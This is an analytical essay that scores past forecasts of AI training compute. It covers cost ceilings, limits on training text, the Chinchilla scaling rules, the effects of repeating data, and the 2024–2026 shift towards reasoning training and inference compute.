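In 2022, members of the team behind Sevilla and colleagues' dataset repeated Carey's calculation with their own growth rate, a doubling every six months. At that slower rate, the trend could continue much longer before cost ended it. They then simulated a gradual return to the old pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every 20 months, and assigned a weight to each of three cases.

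| Price of computation falls tenfold every | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts about | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | Few or none | 8 years | 75% |
| 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 20% |
| 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 5% |

In each simulation, the growth rate is a weighted average of the fast rate and the slow one. The weight on the fast rate declines smoothly and passes one half on the date the simulation drew for the end of the trend. The median path reached 10^25.9 FLOP in 2025 (with an upper bound of 10^26.14) and 10^28.67 FLOP in 2030. The team called these figures projections and did not expect them to be particularly good predictions, partly because they thought Moore's law might break down.

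A reader asked why they had used a doubling time of six months when their own paper found one of about ten months for large-scale systems. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold at the faster rate but only 12-fold at the slower one. The slower rate would have projected about 10^25.2 FLOP for 2025, which turned out to be much too low.

### Scoring the forecasts

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a newer, higher New York Times estimate of nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10^27, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table uses Grok 4 because its release date is close to the dates of two of the forecasts.

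| Forecast | Date | Forecast (FLOP) | Largest estimated run (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's five more years, on Lohn and Musser's trendline | June 2023 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 150× too high |
| Lohn and Musser's trendline, extended | July 2025 | 4.5 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 900× too high |
| 2022 projection, median | 2025 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 6× too low |
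| 2022 projection, upper bound | 2025 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 3.6× too low |
| Growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 | July 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | Within range |

Lohn and Musser expected their trendline to fail, so the 900-fold error in the second row supports their prediction. The error comes from extending the trendline 42 months past late 2021. Doubling every 3.4 months over that period multiplies the late-2021 figure of one million petaFLOPS-days by about 5,200. Their trendline runs well below AlphaGo Zero's compute. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, as Carey did, would raise the error to about 55,000-fold.

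Brockman's forecast was wrong. Carey's limit held, as did Lohn and Musser's, but the trend ended years before either limit required it to. Lyzhov was right that the 3.4-month trend had ended, but made no claim about how fast compute would grow afterwards. Anyone who expected the stall to continue would have greatly underestimated later growth, since compute grew about 1,600-fold in the slightly more than five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.2-fold a year.

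The 2022 projection was more accurate than it appears in the table. If "2025" means the start of that year, the forecast was accurate at that point, because Epoch AI lists no model above 10^26 FLOP before Grok 3 in February 2025. By July, half a year of growth at the projected rate would have doubled both the median and the upper bound. Grok 4 would still exceed the new upper bound, but by less than a factor of two.

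That is within the uncertainty of the estimate. Epoch AI considers its most reliable compute figures accurate to within a factor of 3, the next group to within a factor of 10, and the speculative ones to within a factor of 30. Several developers disclose too little for Epoch AI to estimate their compute directly. A secret run can only raise the true maximum, so undisclosed compute might make the 2022 projection look worse. The 3.4-month trend could not have continued in secret, because a run on that trend in July 2025 would have cost about $2.3 trillion at Lohn and Musser's price, which is too much to hide.

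Missing information also makes it hard to tell whether growth has slowed recently. If GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, the record has only doubled since Grok 4, which is slower than growth of 4 to 5 times a year. But a twofold difference between estimates this uncertain is very weak evidence of a slowdown, and other developers may have trained something larger.

Outsiders can also overestimate training compute. Kaplan (2026), in a statement from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), said that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after the first stage, and that "in many cases they used considerably less". Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, which leaves room for larger exceptions. Nesov had earlier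 guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one line of Claude models, and now thinks that several of them used less than 10^26.

Cotra's forecast has to be judged in dollars. Grok 4's compute would have cost $2.6 billion at Lohn and Musser's 2021 price. Chips have since become cheaper per operation, which lowers that estimate, but the price assumes that chips run at full speed, which they never do, and correcting for this raises it. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 therefore looks right to within a small factor. The forecast growth rate of 1.4-fold a year after 2025 looks too low, since spending on compute at Anthropic and OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year in late 2026.

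### Why the ceiling moved

In 2022, Lohn and Musser called $2 billion a very high price for one model, though within the budget of a nation-state. Private companies now spend on this scale, so the practical ceiling, the amount that a company can justify to its investors, has risen. Nobody has yet tested Carey's ceilings of $20 billion and $200 billion, as even GPT-6 Astra would have cost only about $5 billion at 2021 prices.

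The main reason is revenue. When the commenter asked in 2021 how anyone would pay for a model larger than GPT-3, such models earned very little. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and reached an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026. Companies with that income can treat a $1 billion training run as product development. In 2018, Carey had looked for the money in the research budgets of Amazon and Google, which earned it from other products.

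Investors also paid before the revenue arrived. Parekh, in another issue of the same newsletter, cites a report by The Information that Anthropic had signed about $530 billion of data centre leases. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at $35 billion, which is more than Carey's ceiling for a private experiment. The comparison is a little unfair because a training run uses only part of a data centre's life. If the owner replaced everything after two years, a three-month run would account for an eighth of the cost, or about $4.4 billion. The rest of the time, the owner can serve customers or train other models. This reuse is one reason forecasts that treated a training run as a single scientific project, like a particle accelerator, set the practical limit too low.

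Developers could also take a larger share of existing computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

Lower-precision chips also helped. Lohn and Musser reported that Nvidia's A100 chip offered only 5 percent more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. That figure is for 32-bit numbers, but GPT-3 was trained using 16-bit numbers. For 16-bit matrix arithmetic, Nvidia's specifications and the same rental prices give a gain of about twofold. Lohn and Musser knew that lower precision had made training two to three times faster, but thought the technique was close to its practical limits. Chipmakers have since moved to 8-bit numbers, which usually doubled a chip's speed again. According to Nesov, the gain is 4.4-fold on Rubin, Nvidia's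 newest generation.

These gains matter much less than revenue. A fourfold gain would have delayed Lohn and Musser's crossing dates by two doublings, or about seven months. Lower precision also makes the FLOP an ambiguous unit, since an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each count as one.

The cost-ceiling argument is still sound and also applies to current growth. If the largest run of 2025 cost $1 billion and costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a single run would cost $20 billion in late 2027 and $200 billion in late 2029. OpenAI projects that its spending growth will slow from about 2028, which is between those dates. Because costs now grow more slowly than they did in Carey's calculation, the estimated date is less precise. A tenfold error in the ceiling now moves it by almost two years.

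### Did progress come to rely less on compute?

Lohn and Musser also concluded from the slowdown they expected that AI progress would depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications and less on "massive increases in compute usage". They advised governments to concentrate on talented researchers rather than on outspending rivals on computing power. Their conclusion does not follow from the end of the 3.4-month trend, because compute can fall far behind that trend and still grow very fast.

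The prediction failed in absolute terms. Developers kept increasing training compute more than fourfold a year, and the largest models remained among the most capable.

The forecast looks better when algorithmic progress is measured relative to compute growth. Lohn and Musser noted that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute used by the largest systems rose 300,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed about 20 percent of the combined gain. Compute now grows fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, which puts the share at nearly 60 percent. Epoch's range of twofold to fiftyfold gives a share of 30 to 70 percent. Even the low end is above the earlier share, though the comparison is loose because the early figure describes one image-recognition test, while the later one covers language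 models and includes gains from better data.

Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest evidence for this shift. Nesov quotes the company as saying that some of the 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP "pushed the frontier of capabilities". Those models used at most a fifth of Grok 4's compute and at most five times GPT-4's, three years after GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks that gains in compute efficiency, rather than in absolute compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

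None of this tests Lohn and Musser's fear that algorithms would have to make up for slower growth in compute. Efficiency improved while developers were buying far more chips, for experiments as well as for training. Thompson and colleagues had suggested that finding better algorithms might itself require more computing power. If so, the efficiency gains of these years came partly from the same spending and would slow down with it.

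## Training data as the limiting input

From 2022 many forecasters worried that text, as well as money, would run short, because of a new scaling law rather than a change in supply. In 2024 Epoch AI projected a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP for 2030. Under the scaling law that developers followed in 2020, such a run would need about 11 trillion tokens of text, less than Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. (A token is a word or part of a word, on average about 0.8 English words.) Under the new law, it would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the text on the indexed web.

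### Larger models or more text

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this trade-off on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text to compute raised to the power 0.27. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3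 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia (530 billion) on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues repeated the measurement at DeepMind with over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2-fold.

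"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced much of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the model makes at each step. Developers lower the rate gradually during training, and the model improves a good deal as it falls. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and estimated the results of shorter runs from the error partway through, when the rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have been with schedules matched to their length. As a result, the estimates exaggerated how much text small compute budgets needed, which made the need for text seem to grow slowly with compute.

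Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss, the model's error at predicting the next token:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. The fitted exponents were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Minimising the loss for a given amount of compute leads to what is now called the Chinchilla rule, about 20 tokens per parameter.

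To test it, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Score on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. Its overall score was already above what 73 forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023. The comparison covers only two large training runs, and Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, which was more likely to have included the test questions. But Chinchilla had the advantage on nearly every kind of test.

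### How much text a 2030 training run would need

Combining the two rules gives the number of tokens for any amount of compute C:

tokens = √(20 × C / 6)

For 2 × 10^29 FLOP, this comes to 816 trillion tokens and a model of about 41 trillion parameters. Because the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, overestimating compute by a factor of four overestimates the text needed by only a factor of two.

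The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. It came from training runs of at most a few times 10^21 FLOP, and Hoffmann and colleagues' three fitting methods give different answers when extrapolated this far. Their third method, the loss formula, gives about 2,400 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate that fit using partly reconstructed data and found that the reported confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. The corrected fit agrees with the other two methods and with a ratio of about 20.

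Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that modern designs need far more text than this. Most large models are now sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. With the same compute, they reach a lower loss than dense models, which use all of their parameters, but they need more tokens per active parameter. A January 2025 study that Nesov cites found that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times a dense model's when a model uses an eighth of its parameters, and six times when it uses one in 32. Meta had measured a best ratio of 40 instead of 20 for a dense model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying 40 by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters.

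| Rule | Tokens for 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, starting from GPT-3 | 11 trillion |
| Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter | 816 trillion |
| Chinchilla, original loss formula | 2,400 trillion |
| Nesov's sparse model, 240 per active parameter | 2,800 trillion |

Nesov's figure is the product of results from different models and datasets, so it indicates a possible problem but doesn't measure it precisely. Still, a developer who adopts sparse models to save compute may use up text about three and a half times as fast.

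Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that the indexed web (the pages search engines can reach) holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, or 40 percent of the projected run. Epoch expected the indexed web to grow by 50 percent by 2030. After adding images and video, allowing for repeated use and subtracting poor material, it estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be usable by then. The projected run's data requirement falls inside that range, but the range is 50-fold wide, so it is little help in judging whether data will be short.

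### Forecasts of when text runs out

According to an estimate made soon after Chinchilla, there was only enough good text to train a model 1.6 times as large. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) cited that figure in *Will we run out of data?* and set out to replace it with forecasts of when the text would run out. They projected the growth of training datasets in two ways, from the historical trend and from compute forecasts combined with the Chinchilla rule, and compared both projections with the stock of text.

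*Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) estimated that the stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, was about 9 trillion words, with a median exhaustion date of 2024. It projected that lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050. However, it put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20 percent. According to the paper, developers had hardly tried to use text efficiently because it had never been scarce. Many people repeated the 2024 date without the 20 percent estimate.

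*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised the estimated effective stock of public human text to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It also moved the median date for using all of that text to 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032.

Two findings account for most of the change. Carefully filtered web text proved to train models better than curated collections did, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Developers could also use the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. The estimated stock grew roughly 30-fold, but the projected date moved by only four years. Datasets for frontier language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, and at that rate a 30-fold error in the stock shifts the date by 3.4 years.

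The 2022 forecast was right about demand. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, in 2024, so datasets passed the supposed limit almost exactly on time. Nothing stopped, because the limit was in the wrong place. In 2025 the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout disclosed datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens, well above even the top of the 2022 range for high-quality text. (Both totals include some material other than ordinary human text.)

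The 2024 forecast is harder to score because its interval has only just begun and several leading developers do not publish the size of their datasets. It assumed that a run using all public text would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is estimated at just under 10^27 FLOP. With fivefold growth a year, compute would reach the forecast's level in about two and a half years, so public text would run out in 2029. Nesov's essay predicted that hardware in 2026 would be able to train a model of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which would need 400 trillion tokens if the model were sparse. A run with a quarter of that compute needs half as much text. The Claude models that Anthropic trained with at most 10^26 FLOP would need only 18 trillion tokens by the Chinchilla rule, or 63 trillion by Nesov's.

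The date also depends on how long developers train small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The rule ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so a company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use up the stock in 2027 if they trained at five times the Chinchilla ratio of text to model size, and in 2025 at 100 times the ratio. Meta went that far with its smallest Llama 3 model, but no developer is known to have done so with a frontier model, where the extra training would cost the most.

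### Repeating the same text

Most developers used to train a model on each piece of text only once. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in all their runs, so their formula does not distinguish between new and repeated tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the difference in 2023. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that up to four passes over the data (epochs) were nearly as good as fresh text, that gains remained worthwhile up to about 16 passes, and that gains stopped at around 40.

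They described the falling value of each pass with an exponential, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. The fitted constant R* is about 15. After about 15 repeats, another pass is worth 37 percent as much as a pass over fresh text.

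| Passes over the data | Worth this many passes of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Suppose that by the 2030 run the indexed web has grown to 750 trillion tokens and that developers discard 85 percent of it, as the makers of one well-known filtered dataset did. That leaves 112 trillion tokens. Training on them nine times would have the same effect as training once on 816 trillion fresh tokens, but would take about a quarter more compute. Nesov's sparse model would need the equivalent of 25 times the 112 trillion tokens in fresh text, which is above the ceiling in the table.

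In the formula, extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. Later experiments found that they can do harm. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and found that the loss rose after enough passes because the models overfitted, memorising their training text at the expense of predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, but left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

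Better training methods reduce the damage from limited data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the scaling law and finds that strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero throughout training, cuts that penalty by about 70 percent. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combines such methods with ensembling, which means training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions. The combination matches the performance of the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. If the saving held for frontier models, developers could use about 27 times as much compute on the same text.

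We can only guess whether the experiment's result holds for the indexed web, which is 2.5 million times as large as the dataset it used. The best recipe for training on scarce data is also unsettled. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that earlier scaling laws for scarce data led to poor recommendations because they kept settings such as weight decay the same for models of every size.

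A reader of Nesov's essay raised a different doubt, that a second pass over a very large dataset might add less than the formula predicts. Muennighoff and colleagues used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, while a dataset of 40 trillion may already repeat the same facts and ideas many times in different words. The reader thought this would be easy to test, but nobody in the discussion knew of a test.

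Evidence from another field suggests that the limit on repeating data depends on the model as well as the data. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) trained networks that predict the forces between atoms, making 100 passes over 1 percent of the data. With general-purpose networks, the loss followed the usual scaling law in the early passes and then departed from it. With a network that had the symmetries of physics built in, the loss followed that network's scaling law for all 100 passes. Language has no such exact symmetries, so developers of language models can't copy this remedy directly.

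### Private text, images and video

Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using it would also violate users' privacy on a vast scale, and competing companies own different parts of it. Paying people to write is possible but slow. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

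Images and video are plentiful, but their value for training a language model is uncertain. In 2024, Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online. It treated each image or second of video as 22 tokens, based on an unusually efficient way of encoding images. That adds about 440 trillion tokens, which nearly doubles the stock of data and would support a training run about 3.5 times as large as text alone would. Epoch AI itself concluded that the run could be ten times as large, but that would require tripling the data.

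However, the number of tokens in an image is partly a design choice. One model of the time used 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the same pictures would count as almost 50 times as many tokens without containing any more information. Developers would need to know how much a given amount of video reduces error on language or improves some other skill that people will pay for, but Epoch AI found little research on this. In some experiments, training on a mixture of text with speech or images improved performance on text, but Epoch AI did not consider this enough to show that video could replace missing text.

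### Text written by models

The supply of synthetic data, which models generate, has no fixed limit. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was doubtful about training a model on a quadrillion synthetic tokens, saying "Somehow that seems inefficient" (Fortune, 2024).

Epoch AI estimated how much extra compute synthetic text might require. In its example, a developer uses an existing model to write the training text for a new model trained with ten times the compute. By the Chinchilla rule, the old model has about a third as many parameters as the new one. Letting the old model reason step by step takes about ten times as many operations, and in Epoch AI's earlier work this improved answers as much as ten times the training compute would. Writing one token then takes 10 × 2 × 0.32, or about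 6.3, operations for every parameter of the new model, and training on that token takes 6. Synthetic text would roughly double the compute needed for the run, which at current growth rates would delay a developer by about five months.

That is not much to spend on generated text if it is as good as human writing, but Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative and knew of no frontier model pretrained this way. Generated data has the clearest benefits in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and a developer can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones. Reasoning training relies on this method. To train R1, DeepSeek turned an estimated few tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of generated data.

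Nobody has an equally good check for ordinary prose. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models produce more uniform and less realistic text, though mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Rephrasing existing pages is a more modest method. Maini and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding rephrased versions of noisy web text let small models reach the same results about three times as fast. Rephrasing helps models learn more from facts people have already written down, but it can't supply new facts.

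### Whether the loss curve bends or stops

If developers could neither repeat nor replace text, they could still train larger models on the text they had. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, this shrinks the model term and leaves the data term unchanged. If both exponents are simplified to one third, close to the fitted values, the two terms are equal when compute is split optimally between model size and data. From that point, even an infinitely large model would remove only half of the reducible loss (the part above E). A developer with unlimited text could get the same reduction by making the model and the dataset each eight times as large, which takes 64 times the compute.

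| Increase in compute | Reducible loss left if text grows too | Reducible loss left if text is fixed | Equivalent increase with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 68% | 73% | 6.5× |
| 100× | 46% | 61% | 20× |
| 1,000× | 32% | 55% | 36× |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 64× |

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues similarly calculated a ceiling of up to about 100 times. The loss curve therefore bends gradually towards a floor. With compute growing fivefold a year, each tenfold increase (one row of the table) takes 1.4 years. The additional compute is worth growth of 3.7-fold a year over the first tenfold increase, 2.2-fold over the second and 1.5-fold over the third. In the first year, the slowdown would be hard to tell from ordinary noise.

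The same method gives a rough estimate of the error in a forecast based only on compute. If the 2030 run used 500 trillion tokens once each, it would perform like a run with all the text it needed and more than 90 percent of the compute. If filtering left only 112 trillion tokens, again used once, it would perform like a run of 6 × 10^28 FLOP with enough text, so the forecast would be too optimistic by a factor of 3.4 in compute, or about nine months of growth. For Nesov's sparse model, assuming the same exponents, the factor is about 19, or nearly two years. Repeating the data would shrink these errors.

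After 2030, the errors in a compute-only forecast of the loss grow quickly. If a dense model trains on 112 trillion tokens in a single pass, no amount of compute can lower its loss below what 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP could achieve with unlimited text, which is barely more compute than the projected run. If developers could repeat the text as productively as Muennighoff and colleagues' formula implies, this compute limit would rise 270-fold, or about three and a half years of growth. Beyond that, the forecast will hold only if synthetic data, video or a more efficient method works.

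The formula leaves out two things that could make the bend sharper or gentler. It assumes that additional text resembles the text already used, but developers probably use their best sources first. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also points out that it has no term for overfitting and predicts an infinite loss as the amount of data approaches zero, although a real model would do no worse than an uninformed guess. Bryant's alternative gives the Chinchilla allocation when data is free and moves towards smaller datasets and more passes as data gets more expensive. Scarce text then has the same effect as expensive text, and a developer can partly make up for the shortage by using more compute.

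Developers can keep training compute on trend without fresh text by training larger models or repeating the same text many times, but each additional FLOP then improves the model less. Developers who notice the smaller gains may instead move compute out of pretraining, and reasoning training gave them another use for it before public text had run out.

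## The move to reasoning training and inference compute, 2024–2026

In late 2024, news reports said that AI companies were seeing diminishing gains from larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines declaring that scaling was dead. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to support those headlines. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

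The best scores on broad measures of capability began to rise faster, because developers had found a way to get more performance from the same amount of compute. A forecaster who equated AI progress with pretraining would have expected a slowdown.

### Why developers stopped enlarging pretraining runs

There is little evidence that pretraining had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta released these models within eight months, too short a time for methods to change much. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored on or above the resulting trend. This comparison assumes that a relationship measured on Meta's models also holds for OpenAI's.

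OpenAI would have struggled to fit the next increase in pretraining compute onto its available chips. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed at least 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of this size would have occupied around half of them for three months. The company also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

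### How reasoning training works

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained model. The developer gives it problems whose answers a computer can check, lets it write out a long chain of steps for each, and rewards the chains that reach a correct answer. This process, called reinforcement learning (RL), makes similar chains more likely. The model gets better at individual steps and learns to make good use of much longer chains. Longer chains take more inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model.

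OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement learning (RL) compute and the other against inference compute, both on a logarithmic scale. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared their slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through training alone would take 10,000 times the RL compute. The training curve for o3, the successor to o1, has a similar slope.

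Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning version. On three mathematics and science benchmarks, the gain was equivalent to around a tenfold increase, though estimates for individual models ranged from no gain to 100-fold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth. The reasoning versions probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the ordinary ones.

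Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much of the gain came from reasoning training and how much from longer thinking. Both compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is probably the same model with reasoning training added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking. Epoch AI credited training and longer thinking about equally, which would make each worth roughly a factor of three. Ord attributed most of the gain to chains of thought about 30 times as long. Part of the disagreement arises because Epoch AI's share for training includes some extra inference, since even without extended thinking the newer model generates two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

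The benefit also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models gained a lot in mathematics but very little in writing fiction or in guessing where someone took a photograph.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains OpenAI's choice with rough numbers. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it, for example $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new methods, they could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training.

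OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. But reasoning training requires a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs problems that people must collect or write. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore put as much reasoning training as it could into a smaller model and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came only from training done after pretraining.

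These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The compute used to develop the flagship model therefore probably rose, even though its final training run used less.

### How long a small training stage can outgrow the total

Reasoning training could grow extremely fast because it started so small. The table shows how total training compute grows when a developer keeps pretraining fixed and repeatedly increases reasoning training tenfold.

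| Reasoning training as a share of pretraining | Total, with pretraining as 1 | Increase in the total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2× |

If reasoning training starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute and pretraining stays fixed, the first tenfold increase in reasoning training raises total training compute by 9 percent. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly 10. From then on, reasoning training can grow only about as fast as the developer's total training compute.

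The time until that happens depends on the size of the gap and on the two growth rates:

years left = log(total compute ÷ reasoning compute) ÷ log(yearly growth of reasoning compute ÷ yearly growth of total compute)

Josh You estimated these quantities for Epoch AI in May 2025. OpenAI had said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, almost certainly meaning reasoning training. Total training compute, by comparison, was growing about fourfold a year. Few developers had disclosed how much reasoning training they did, and the disclosed amounts varied enormously. The table adds Epoch AI's assumed range for OpenAI's o-series and Ord's reading of a chart from xAI.

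| Model | Reasoning training (FLOP) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10^20 | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10^23 | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10^23 | About 20% |
| OpenAI's o-series | Not disclosed | 1–30% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not disclosed | About 100% |

Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on reasoning written by other models, so their low figures don't show how much compute it takes to reach the frontier. R1 is a better starting point. In January 2025, its reasoning training used about 170 times less compute than a training run of 10^26 FLOP, roughly the largest at the time. If reasoning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, the formula implies that the gap would close in 8 to 15 months, between September 2025 and April 2026. Josh You expected it to close by 2026. A gap ten times as wide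 would have taken only three to seven months longer to close.

Growth could also have stopped sooner for two other reasons. Reasoning training needs varied problems at the right level of difficulty, and Josh You thought that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough of them. Each training run might also need so many experiments that the run itself would be only a small part of the total cost.

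### The dates that forecasters gave

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that companies were at a "crossover point". Spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning (RL) was enough for huge gains, he wrote, and companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions or billions. In September, Epoch AI wrote that growth in this training could probably not last "much more than a year". Ord estimated in November that developers had already increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He expected perhaps another 10-fold or 100-fold increase before further growth became expensive.

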